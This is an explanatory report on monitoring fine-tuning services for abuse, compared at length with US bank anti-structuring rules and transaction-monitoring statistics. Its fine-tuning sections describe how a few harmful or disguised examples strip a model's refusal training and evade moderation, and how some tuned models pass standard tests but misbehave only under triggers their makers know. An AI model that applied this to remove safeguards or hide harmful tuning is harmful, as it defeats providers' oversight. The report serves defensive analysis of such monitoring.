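# Per-item moderation and account-level monitoring for abuse of model customization

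## What is being monitored, and at which level?

Per-item moderation and account-level monitoring are two ways for an AI company to look for abuse when customers customize its models. Under per-item moderation, the company accepts or rejects each training example on its own. Under account-level monitoring, it judges a customer by everything they do under one account over time. AI companies have relied mostly on per-item moderation, but some abuse can be detected only by looking at many examples, training runs or accounts together. Banks faced a similar problem when customers split large cash deposits into small ones, and they responded by monitoring customers as well as transactions. Whether AI companies should do the same depends partly on what data they can examine and what they can learn from it.

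### How a customer fine-tunes a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a customer's own examples, which changes how the model behaves. An example is usually a prompt paired with the answer the customer wants. For instance, a law firm might upload two thousand contract clauses, each with a summary in the firm's house style.

OpenAI's *supervised fine tuning* guide divides fine-tuning into four steps: build a dataset, upload it, create a training job, and evaluate the resulting model. The customer can also choose settings such as the number of passes over the data, as *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) explains. The provider then trains a copy of its model and hosts it. The customer sends prompts to the copy and receives answers but never handles its internal parameters. A fine-tuning job is one such training run, together with its dataset,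 settings and resulting model.

This arrangement gives the provider an unusually good view, because every example an abuser trains on and every later prompt to the finished model must pass through the provider's systems. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending such services, assumes that the provider fully controls the training process, which fairly describes the commercial product.

In January 2024, Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since begun winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users cannot join, existing users can create jobs for some more months, and their fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires the base models.

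### Three different problems

Providers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training in three ways that call for different responses.

One target of monitoring is openly harmful training data. The Stanford HAI brief describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now old models, were fine-tuned on ten explicitly harmful examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 cost less than $0.20. Afterwards, both models complied with most harmful requests, including kinds the examples had not covered. The brief concludes that the training taught the models nothing new but removed their general tendency to refuse.

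Harmless data can weaken the same safeguards by accident. When the team trained models on popular datasets with no objectionable content, the models again answered more harmful requests, though the damage was smaller. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found this in Llama 2 and Mistral models after training on maths problems, sentiment labels and code, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found it in models that take sound as input. The usual explanation is that training rewards the model for doing the customer's task and does nothing to preserve its refusals. Some harmless examples do much more damage than others, according to the review of earlier work in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026).

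The remaining problem is disguised data, which a customer chooses because it looks harmless but serves a harmful end. The Stanford HAI researchers needed only 10 to 100 such examples, and moderation tools flagged none of them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes the hardest cases as datasets in which every example is benign if judged alone.

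Training data can have harmful content, a harmful effect on the model, or a customer's bad intent behind it, and these do not always occur together. Openly harmful data has bad content that a reader can see. Accidental weakening involves only a bad effect, while disguised data combines a bad effect and bad intent with content that looks fine. A check on content will therefore catch openly harmful data and little else. A test of the trained model's behaviour may catch the other two, but it will have trouble telling them apart, since a careless customer and a malicious one can end up with similar models. Even openly harmful data does not prove bad intent. *Antibody* allows for users who include harmful examples unintentionally, and some customers need violent or abusive text to train a filter against it.

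### Five levels of judgment

A provider can assess an item, a job, a trained model, an account or a network of accounts. Each successive level provides evidence that the previous one lacks and allows a stronger response.

In per-item moderation, the evidence is the text of a single training example. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, quoted an Azure error message that reported a count of 70 for violence and pointed to line numbers. The natural response is to drop or rewrite those lines, which is quick and accuses nobody. This didn't help Ayala, whose organization was building a classifier and considered the lines essential. Nobody can tell from a violent sentence alone whether the model is being trained to produce similar text or to recognize it.

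At the job level, the provider examines the whole dataset and the job's settings. It can check what share of the examples were flagged, whether the examples form a pattern, and whether they fit the customer's stated task. If it finds a problem, it can refuse the run. Microsoft fails a job, without charge, when its scan finds harmful content above a set severity. OpenAI has a similar block, and a customer who encountered it posted the error message in *Fine-tuning blocked*. The message said that the file contained "too many examples" that broke policy, or that it tried to create outputs that did. The customer reported having run every entry through OpenAI's own moderation model at a very strict setting and found nothing. If that account is right, OpenAI based its decision on more than a count of flagged examples, and the customer had no way to learn what else it considered.

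Once the model is trained, the provider can observe its behaviour instead of predicting it. Microsoft tests each model for harmful responses after training and before the customer can deploy it. *CANARY* (2026) proposes examining the model's internal activity, where it argues that contamination leaves traces before it appears in any answer. Egler and colleagues give an AI auditor the dataset, the original model and the tuned one, so that it can test the tuned model for problems the data suggests. Examining the data and model together in this way is a job-level audit. If the result is bad, the provider can withhold the model without closing the customer's account.

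At the account level, the provider can see earlier jobs, rejected uploads, what changed between a rejected upload and the next attempt, and the prompts that the customer sends to the finished model. It can compare all this with what it knows about who the customer is. To do so it needs a stateful monitor, one that takes earlier activity into account when it judges new activity. Possible responses range from requesting more information, through limiting use, to closing the account. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts per-account rate limits, access control and suspension among the few controls that a customer cannot disable by fine-tuning the model, however extensively. Closing an account ends all of the customer's legitimate work as well as the suspicious activity, so a provider should want stronger evidence for it than for dropping a line of data.

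The level above the single account is the network of accounts. Several accounts may share a payment card, upload overlapping datasets or act in close succession, and a provider that links them can suspend them together or warn other companies. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), financial authorities care about this level because criminals work through many accounts at several institutions. Its Project Aurora tested network analysis across banks on simulated data. Linking accounts can also produce errors, since two unrelated start-ups that download the same public dataset in the same week will look coordinated.

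### The customer with $9,900

American banks must report a person's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in one day, whether in one transaction or several, according to *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. The threshold was still $10,000 in June 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that it was more than fifty years old. The Treasury is considering raising it, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

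*Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for American bank examiners gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. If the customer deposits another $9,900 on Friday, there is still no single deposit or daily total that crosses the reporting threshold. The customer may be structuring, which means splitting transactions so that each avoids a reporting threshold, or may own a restaurant that takes in about that much. The legal definition of structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which the amounts alone cannot prove. The manual therefore tells banks not to assume structuring from two such deposits and to look at the account's history and other information about the customer.

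*Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2022) describes the move from transactions to accounts mathematically. Let x be the recorded features of one transaction, and let y equal 1 if the bank ought to report it. The monitoring system estimates the probability P(y = 1 | x) and raises an alarm when the estimate reaches a threshold ε. Because a single transaction is often hard to judge, the bank can redefine x and y to describe an account or a client. At the account level, x can be a summary, such as total cash in a month, or the full set of transactions. A summary is very useful for detecting $9,900 deposits because the bank knows which totals to compute, but a provider facing disguised training data may not know what to summarize.

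FinCEN's leaflet also describes a case that monitoring each account separately would miss. A couple sell a vehicle for $15,000 in cash. They put $9,500 into their joint account in two deposits and $5,500 into a sister's account, and the $5,500 later returns to them. Only a bank that connects the accounts can see the whole sum.

The comparison between banks and AI providers may fail at several points. The most important is that a provider can test the trained model with questions before anyone uses it. Laundered money works like any other money, so a bank must infer wrongdoing from the pattern of deposits. If tests of models were reliable, there would be much less reason to monitor customers, because the provider could stop a harmful model without judging the person who ordered it. They are not yet reliable. Egler and colleagues show that some abusive models look fairly safe on a standard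 test and misbehave only under conditions that their makers know.

Training examples also add up differently from cash deposits. Three deposits of $9,900 make $29,700 wherever the customer makes them, but training examples combine only inside a model, so an abuser gains less by spreading them over unrelated jobs than by spreading cash over branches. A deposit of $9,900 is also conspicuously close to the $10,000 reporting threshold, whereas a training example that is harmless by itself need not be close to any threshold.

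### Counting the errors

Monitors at every level make mistakes, and the same few measures describe those mistakes. Suppose a provider handles 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are abusive, and its monitor flags 56% of the abusive jobs and 1% of the legitimate ones. Egler and colleagues report roughly these percentages for their auditor with all its tools. The share of abusive jobs is an assumption that matches the one in 1,000 that *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes for laundering.

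| | Abusive jobs | Legitimate jobs | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 999 | 1,055 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 98,901 | 98,945 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are abusive before any monitoring: 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of abusive cases that the monitor flags: 56 out of 100, or 56%.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that the monitor flags: 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.
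- The false alarm share is the share of flags that prove wrong: 999 out of 1,055, or about 95%.

The last two figures have the same numerator and differ only in the denominator. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the false alarm share is f(1 − b) / (f(1 − b) + db). If one job in ten were abusive, the same monitor would have a false alarm share of about 14%. In the auditor's own trial, 160 audits concerned abusive models and 100 concerned legitimate ones, so a 1% false positive rate meant one wrong flag and about 90 correct ones. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that detection and false positive rates are generally treated as properties of a medical test, while the chance that a positive result is correct changes with how common the disease is.

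Banks and AI researchers use "false positive rate" for different quantities. When *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites rates of 95–98% for rule-based bank systems, the term means the share of alerts that are wrong. Jensen and Iosifidis describe the same quantity, without using the term, when they write that over 98% of alarms can be false positives. Egler and colleagues' 1% is the share of legitimate cases that are flagged. The monitor in the table has a 1% rate by the researchers' definition and a 95% rate by the banks', so comparing 98% with 1% does not show that the AI auditor is far more precise than the banks' systems. *False Positive Rate*, an explainer on the confusion, recommends a separate name for the share of flags that are wrong.

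AUC summarizes the performance of a monitor that gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers. It is the chance that a random abusive case scores above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Google's *roc and auc* page, it does not depend on the threshold for a flag. That makes it convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in use. When Egler and colleagues' auditor could read only the training data, its AUC was 0.849 and it caught 23.1% of abusive cases at a 1% false positive rate. With all its tools, its AUC fell to 0.811, but it caught 56.2% at the same false positive rate. According to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, when laundering is so rare, a system with a high AUC can still produce more false alarms than investigators can handle. The paper instead reports how much laundering a system finds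 when at least 90% of its alerts must be right.

An error rate also means little unless the reader knows whether it was measured per example, per job or per account. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples will flag about ten in an honest dataset of 1,000, so a provider that refused every job with a flagged example would refuse nearly everybody. Rejecting only datasets with too much flagged content avoids that. The same problem arises when a customer runs many jobs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of legitimate jobs and its errors are independent, a customer who runs 50 honest jobs has about a 39% chance of at least one flag. Real errors probably cluster, because a customer whose work looks odd once is likely to look odd again. Fewer honest customers would then get a flag, but those who did would get several, and they would look like repeat offenders to a monitor that counts flags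 per account.

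## How did anti-money-laundering monitoring come to look at customers?

American banks came to monitor their customers in stages, as Congress and the Treasury added duties to an early rule about large cash transactions, which is still in force.

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were making more use of banks as intermediaries, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a case about structuring (splitting up transactions to avoid reports). Under the Act, the Treasury required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. It could have required customers to report them too but chose not to. If a customer kept each transaction at or below $10,000, neither the bank nor the customer had to file a report.

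The $10,000 reporting threshold was much higher in real terms when it was introduced than it is now. The *Joint Letter to Treasury Department on Raising SAR and CTR Thresholds* from ICBA, a lobby for community banks, dates the threshold to 1972. $10,000 in 1970 was worth nearly $80,000 in 2025 money, according to the inflation figures in McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025).

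### Adding up a day's cash

The cash report covers a day's total, so a customer can't avoid it by splitting one deposit into two on the same day. *Aggregation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to add together the transactions it knows are by or for the same person, across all its domestic branches, counting cash in and cash out separately. Money deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day, so deposits of $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday are reportable as a total of $12,000.

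This rule already requires the bank to know who is depositing the money. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* says the report must include specific details, such as a driver's licence number, and the bank may not just write "known customer". It can be difficult to decide whose money it is. FinCEN has had to rule on a case where the owner of three incorporated businesses regularly used one business's account to pay the others' expenses, and it later issued more guidance on when a bank should add such transactions together.

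A bank that keeps daily totals is running a stateful monitor, but the totals reset each day, so a customer who waits until the next day starts again from zero.

### The crime of structuring

Before 1986, prosecutors had to fit this kind of evasion into other offences. In a case decided in 1983 by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, the defendant had exchanged about $185,200 in cash for some 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, using several names, some false. Prosecutors charged the defendant with concealing facts from the government. The defendant argued that nobody can unlawfully conceal what they have no duty to report. The court rejected this argument, but the argument exposed a weakness in the law, which placed the duty to report only on banks.

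Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, in what is now section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. A Senate report gave the example of a person who converts $18,000 in cash into two $9,000 cheques, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will file a report. Neither a single-transaction rule nor a daily total at one bank would catch that person. The section forbids structuring only when it is "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Under FinCEN's otherwise broad definition, structuring can involve any amount of cash and any number of people, banks or days.

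Waldemar Ratzlaf's case tested what a prosecutor had to prove about the customer's state of mind. In October 1988 Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino and came back a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. According to the dissenting opinion, Ratzlaf and his wife bought cheques of $9,500 each. At some banks they tried to buy two at once, learned that the bank would have to file a report, and cancelled.

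A jury convicted Ratzlaf, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty clause at the time applied to people who "willfully" broke the law. The majority read this to mean that the government had to prove both that Ratzlaf meant to avoid the reports and that he knew structuring was illegal. It reasoned that people split up cash for many reasons, some of them harmless. It cited a person who had received a large cash gift from an "eccentric old woman" who kept hundreds of thousands of dollars in her house. The recipient said the small deposits were meant to protect her privacy and avoid attracting burglars. The majority also cited property investors who were hiding cash from one partner's spouse, which is not money laundering. The government never alleged that Ratzlaf's own cash came from crime.

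The dissenters thought the ruling would make most structuring cases very hard to prosecute. Congress sided with them and deleted the word "willful" from the structuring law, as Williams recounts in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. The U.S. Code now sets a maximum of five years in prison for breaking that law, or ten years if the person is also breaking another law or is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

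Congress removed the need to prove that the customer knew the law, but prosecutors must still prove purpose. If two shopkeepers make identical deposits of honest takings, only one who split them up to avoid the paperwork is guilty. In Ratzlaf's case, the cancelled purchases were better evidence of purpose than the completed ones, and a monitor that recorded only completed transactions would have missed them. The same is true of a fine-tuning customer's rejected uploads, which a provider misses if it keeps records only of the jobs that ran.

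### Reports of suspicion and checks on identity

The 1986 law applied to customers, but the authorities also needed banks to tell them about suspected structuring. A 1992 act let the Treasury require reports of suspicious transactions, and in 1996 regulators introduced the suspicious activity report, which banks use to tell the authorities about conduct they suspect.

For a cash report, a teller only has to determine whether a deposit exceeds $10,000, not why the customer made it, but a suspicious activity report requires grounds for suspicion. According to FinCEN (2025), a bank must file one when a transaction "involves or aggregates at least $5,000" and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, among other things, that someone designed it to evade a reporting rule. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can't escape the duty by ignoring its own records.

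A bank can recognize unusual behaviour only if it knows what is usual for the customer. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, directed the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying customers. Since 2003, banks have had to obtain a name, address, date of birth and identification number from each person who opens an account, and to verify the person's identity. A 2016 Treasury rule also requires banks to find out who owns or controls a company that opens an account, and to understand the account's purpose well enough to build a risk profile. Banks can compare later deposits with what they learn from these know-your-customer checks.

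### Five deposits of $9,000

Suppose a woman opens a business account and says she is a garden designer whose clients pay by bank transfer. The bank verifies her identity and records in her customer profile that it expects little or no cash. Over the next two weeks, she makes five cash deposits of $9,000, each on a different business day.

The bank also has a scenario rule, which describes a pattern that its software looks for in every account. Banks choose their own rules, and FinCEN expects the choice to reflect the bank's products, locations and customers. In this illustration, the rule raises an alert when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within 14 days.

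| Check | What the bank calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single transaction | $9,000, five times | No cash report |
| Same-day total | $9,000 on the busiest day | No cash report |
| Customer-level rule | Three near-threshold deposits by the third visit, then five, worth $45,000 | Alert at the third deposit |

If the customer had made two of the deposits on the same business day, the bank would have had to report the combined $18,000. Because the deposits were made on separate days, only the customer-level rule produces a report.

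An alert only puts the account in a queue for an analyst, who compares the deposits with the profile, looks at earlier months and may ask the customer where the cash came from. In this case the deposits plainly conflict with the profile. If the designer has no good explanation, the bank has reason to suspect structuring and must file a report, since the total is far above the $5,000 threshold. It normally has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect.

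If the analyst finds a good explanation, the bank dismisses the alert. According to FinCEN, the bank does not have to record why, though it may choose to, and a short statement is usually enough. Keeping no record of dismissals saves work but makes it harder for the bank to learn which of its scenario rules waste analysts' time.

Filing a suspicious activity report does not oblige a bank to close the account, and a bank may close an account because it no longer wants the risk. A bank must never reveal that it has filed a report, and banks have sometimes taken this to mean that they should say nothing at all. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a joint statement that the regulators issued in September 2026 to correct this. A bank may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer, and may say that a closure relates to suspected fraud.

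Now suppose a garden centre makes the same five deposits on the same days. It takes in about $4,500 in cash each working day, and the owner empties the safe every second day. The software raises the same alert. This time the analyst finds that the business has always handled cash, that its till receipts match the deposits, and that it has made deposits in a similar pattern for years, so the bank dismisses the alert.

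The garden centre's honest takings don't quite prove that the owner is innocent, because people can structure deposits of honest money too. A better test is how the owner deposits cash in May, when sales double. An owner who isn't trying to stay under the threshold will probably start depositing $18,000 at a time, and the bank will routinely file cash reports. Switching to daily deposits of $9,000 would give the analyst a reason to ask why, though there may be an innocent answer, such as an insurance policy that limits how much cash an employee can carry. The bank can make this comparison only if it has months of history for the account.

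### A second layer of monitoring

Banks still judge individual transactions as well as customers. The American Bankers Association puts the number of cash transaction reports at 20 million a year. The association, which lobbies for banks, considers this a waste of effort, but it asks for shorter forms, simpler rules for adding up transactions and a reporting threshold of at least $30,000, not an end to the reports.

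Even the requirement to file suspicious activity reports is partly a rule about transactions. A transaction, or several added together, triggers the legal duty to report, and the bank uses what it knows about the customer to interpret them. Since 1970, banks have come to consider longer periods and more information about the person. This gives AI providers a precedent for adding account-level monitoring while keeping per-item checks.

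The newer rule also depends on the older one. A run of $9,000 deposits is suspicious only because some customers want to stay under the public reporting threshold of $10,000. If Congress raised the threshold to $30,000, customers avoiding reports would have no reason to stop at $9,000, and banks would have to rewrite their scenario rules to look for deposits just under the new figure.

A customer-level pattern alone still does not require a report. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators said that a bank need not report a series of transactions near $10,000 if it has no information that the customer designed them to evade the rules. Banks had been filing many such reports as a precaution. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance* recounts that Treasury Under Secretary Hurley called the time and money spent on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient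 and unnecessary.

The same answers also covered customers a bank has already reported. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time this suggestion came to look like an obligation to reopen every reported customer's file. FinCEN now says that banks don't need a separate review if their ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to catch further suspicious activity. A bank that still chooses the 90-day cycle would file its first report by day 30 and the next by day 150.

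The answers did not change the law, but Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity* notes that they soften stricter readings in earlier guidance. They leave banks free to use automated monitoring, so a bank can still raise alerts about five deposits of $9,000, but it need not file a report unless it finds some reason to doubt the customer's purpose.

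### The rules in late 2026

Most of the larger American changes under discussion are still proposals. A House bill to raise the reporting thresholds passed the Financial Services Committee by 30 votes to 24 in January 2026 (ICBA, 2026). Its sponsor, Barry Loudermilk, later tried to amend the annual defence bill to raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and the suspicious activity threshold to $10,000, according to America's Credit Unions' *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA*. The Treasury is considering thresholds that depend partly on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS. A bank might then have to report a $15,000 deposit by a new customer but not by an old one, so the transaction rule itself would include a judgment about the customer.

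The threshold has gone down in some places. The Treasury suspects drug cartels of moving cash across the Mexican border, so FinCEN has ordered money services businesses in certain Texas and New Mexico zip codes to report cash transactions of between $1,000 and $10,000. FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, and it runs until March 1, 2027. If the customer took the five $9,000 deposits to one of these businesses, it would have to report each one. In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a separate plan to lower the record-keeping threshold for some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports.

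Regulators also want to change how they judge a bank's monitoring programme, meaning its policies, staff and systems. FinCEN and most of the bank regulators published proposals in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. Under the proposals, banks would concentrate on higher-risk customers and activities, and supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures instead of technical slips. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) concludes that the programmes' essential structure would stay the same. FinCEN aims for its rule to take effect 12 months after it becomes final, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

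FinCEN has loosened some identity checks. In 2025 it let banks obtain a customer's tax number from a third party. Its director, Andrea Gacki, told Congress that this reduced the burden on banks without raising the risk of illicit activity (*Statement by FinCEN Director Andrea M. Gacki*). In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time the company opens another account.

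In November 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would make the relief on company owners permanent, specify what banks must find out about each owner, and confirm that banks may ask for more, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Comments close on January 19, 2027. American companies have been permanently exempt from reporting their owners to FinCEN since August 2026, so what banks ask about owners matters more.

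In 2024 the European Union adopted a single regulation that will replace much of its members' national law on money laundering from July 10, 2027. Banks will have to identify customers, monitor the relationship for as long as it lasts and report suspicions whatever the amount. The regulation also sets a fixed threshold, banning cash payments of more than €10,000 to businesses, including payments split into linked parts. Bank deposits are exempt, but banks must report those above the limit to the national authority that collects such reports.

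## How well does customer-level transaction monitoring work?

A bank's monitoring can fail at three points. Its alerts may pick out the wrong customers. Its reports may be accurate but useless to investigators. Investigators may make good use of the reports without reducing how much money criminals launder. There is less evidence about each point than about the one before, because banks count their alerts and agencies count some of their uses of reports, but nobody can measure how much money is laundered.

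### The 95% figure

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of alerts are false. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, gives that range as an average for banks' monitoring systems. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, credits it to a report by the accounting firm PwC. Furst does not say how many banks PwC looked at or what counted as a false alert. The figure has also changed as people repeated it. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a 2025 report on an experiment with simulated payments, says many banks' rates are "as high as 95%" and cites a study of opinions within the industry.

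Surveys of banks are clearer about what they counted. *The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring* (2010), by the accounting firm EY and ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, is based on more than 50 responses from compliance officers at large institutions. ACAMS and EY asked what share of alerts was "productive", a generous standard that included any alert worth investigating, even if the investigation found nothing. The average answer was 24%, but a few very high answers pulled it up, and more than half of the respondents said 10% or less.

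EY (2018) later surveyed mostly European banks about what happened to their alerts. In retail banking, 14% led to a suspicious activity report. Analysts investigated about 9% more without filing a report, and closed about 76% at the first check. False alarms therefore made up 86% of alerts if a good alert must lead to a report, and 77% if it only has to deserve an investigation. In the banks' trading businesses, 0.2% of alerts led to a report. The average across all respondents had barely changed since 2014, although the banks had spent heavily on their systems.

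American figures support the same conclusion. *Getting to Effectiveness* describes a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby for large banks. The 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. That suggests about 96% of alerts were false alarms, though the ratio is rough because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports begin with an employee's suspicion instead.

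The 90 to 95% range fairly describes the share of alerts that banks dismiss, though the share varies widely between lines of business. It does not measure how often the software is wrong about laundering, because all these counts treat the bank's own decision as correct. An alert counts as correct even if the bank filed its report only as a precaution, and as false if a launderer gave the bank a plausible story. The counts are also old, and according to INFORMS's *10 Principles for Better Transaction Monitoring* (2025), even large regulated institutions have since replaced rules with machine-learning models.

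### Why it helps to judge accounts

False alarms make up a large share of flags partly because laundering is rare, and it is rarer among transactions than among accounts. In the simulated payments for Hertha, 1% of accounts but only 0.04% of transactions were criminal, proportions that the BIS Innovation Hub considers realistic. At those proportions, a monitor that catches 56% of criminal cases and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones would be wrong in about 98% of its flags if it judged transactions, compared with about 64% if it judged accounts.

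Judging accounts has this advantage only if the monitor is about as accurate with accounts as with transactions. It may be more accurate with accounts, because an account's history contains more evidence, or less accurate, because a launderer can hide a few bad payments among hundreds of ordinary ones.

Compliance officers in the ACAMS and EY survey rated rules and comparisons with the customer's own past behaviour as the most effective techniques. They rated comparisons with the behaviour a bank expected of the customer among the least effective, along with searches for undeclared links between accounts, where poor data tended to produce many false matches. If they were right, a bank learns more from months of a garden designer's deposits than from what the designer told it on opening the account. These ratings came from the people who ran the systems, though, and nobody tested the techniques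 against each other.

Broad customer labels also seem to be weak evidence. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey had classed about 2.36 million customers as high risk. At the median bank, roughly 6% of high-risk customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report in 2017.

Many banks that say they monitor customers do not look at all of a customer's accounts together. EY found that 53% of respondents created alerts for each account separately. Those that combined a customer's accounts across the whole business were mostly smaller banks with simpler operations. Much of the evidence on customer-level monitoring therefore describes software that checks one account at a time, after which an analyst may look up the customer's other accounts.

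The software also doesn't find everything that banks know about. The officers in the 2010 survey estimated that about 51% of their meaningful investigations began with the software, 34% with employees who noticed something odd, and 14% with checks on new customers.

### What investigators do with the reports

Banks have long complained that the authorities ignore most of what they file. The Bank Policy Institute found that, among banks in the 2018 survey that kept records of law enforcement enquiries, a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports drew any follow-up. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate the same year, put the figure below 10% overall and close to zero for some kinds of report. If 4% of alerts become reports and 4% of reports draw a follow-up, about one alert in 600 leads an investigator to contact the bank.

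How often investigators contact a bank is an incomplete measure of how useful its reports are, because they can read a report without telling the bank. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports more than 63.9 million searches that year of its data, which includes suspicious activity reports, cash reports and a few other kinds. About 61 million of these searches came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems, so many were probably automatic searches whose results nobody read.

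Investigators say the reports are useful. Lormel (2018) told the Senate that they were essential to law enforcement's defence against terrorists and other criminals. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by Congress's audit office, GAO, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. More than 72% said they had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and these users most often found them useful for identifying new subjects. In fiscal 2025, 91% of the users who answered FinCEN's survey called the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% said it had helped them open a new investigation or examination. However, only about 1,400 people answered, while FinCEN had more than 12,000 users a year earlier, according to its *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). Those who find the data useful were probably more willing to reply.

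The share of FBI investigations linked to financial reports is a poor guide to the share of those reports that are useful. FinCEN reports that the share of active investigations with links to suspicious activity reports or cash reports ranged from 15.1% in the international terrorism programme to 47.6% in the programme on organized drug crime. Across the five programmes it lists, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named an FBI subject. Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, so these were about 0.4% of the total. That figure understates the reports' value, because other agencies also use them and a report that nobody needs this year may help next year.

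The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service, IRS-CI, found that 66.8% of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one cash report, but this does not prove that the reports helped. Someone who runs a busy restaurant may have dozens, and IRS-CI has not published the share for similar people whom it does not suspect. It also reports a 98% conviction rate in cases with a report on file, but gives no rate for cases without one.

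Data on how cases begin are better evidence. IRS-CI traced 11.7% of its new investigations in fiscal 2025 to a report. According to FinCEN, 89.3% of those investigations began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, which works out to about 10.4% and 1.1% of all new investigations. Banks and others filed 21.5 million cash reports, more than four times the number of suspicious activity reports, so a suspicious activity report was roughly forty times as likely as a cash report to start a case.

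These figures are the closest thing in the public record to a comparison between judging customers and applying a fixed rule to transactions, and they strongly favour judging customers. The comparison isn't clean, because before a suspicious activity report reaches the government, an analyst has already discarded most of the alerts and written an account of what looked wrong. Some reports also concern a single transaction, or start with an employee who noticed something. The figures therefore support combining monitoring with human review, but they don't show how much the software contributed.

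Cash reports seem to be more useful once a case is open. IRS (2026) argues that they give investigators concrete records of transactions, which often serve as evidence of a crime. In 89.1% of the investigations whose main subject had a cash report, at least one report added up several transactions in a day, so the old transaction rule is useful partly because of simple bookkeeping about customers.

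### Project Aurora

A bank sees only its own part of a scheme that runs through several banks. American banks are allowed to share information about suspected laundering with each other, but few suspicious activity reports mention such sharing. According to FinCEN, about 65,000 did in fiscal 2025, or about 1.4% of the total, up from 48,000 a year earlier.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* tested what banks could gain by pooling their data. Real payment records are hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated them. They built a map of relationships, such as who works for whom and who shops where, and tuned it to patterns in real domestic payments. They then generated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries.

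They inserted two kinds of laundering into this traffic. In a layering scheme, money leaves one account, spreads through several layers of other accounts and comes together again at the end. In a smurfing scheme, someone deposits cash in amounts below the reporting threshold and then moves it through a network of accounts. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

The researchers compared five monitors. One applied rules like those banks commonly use. Two others, a logistic regression and an ordinary neural network, learned from examples labelled as criminal or legitimate. An isolation forest looked for unusual behaviour without any labels. A graph neural network also learned from labelled examples, but it treated accounts as points and payments as lines between them, so it could learn from the shape of the whole network. Each monitor worked with data from a single institution, then a whole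 country, then all six countries.

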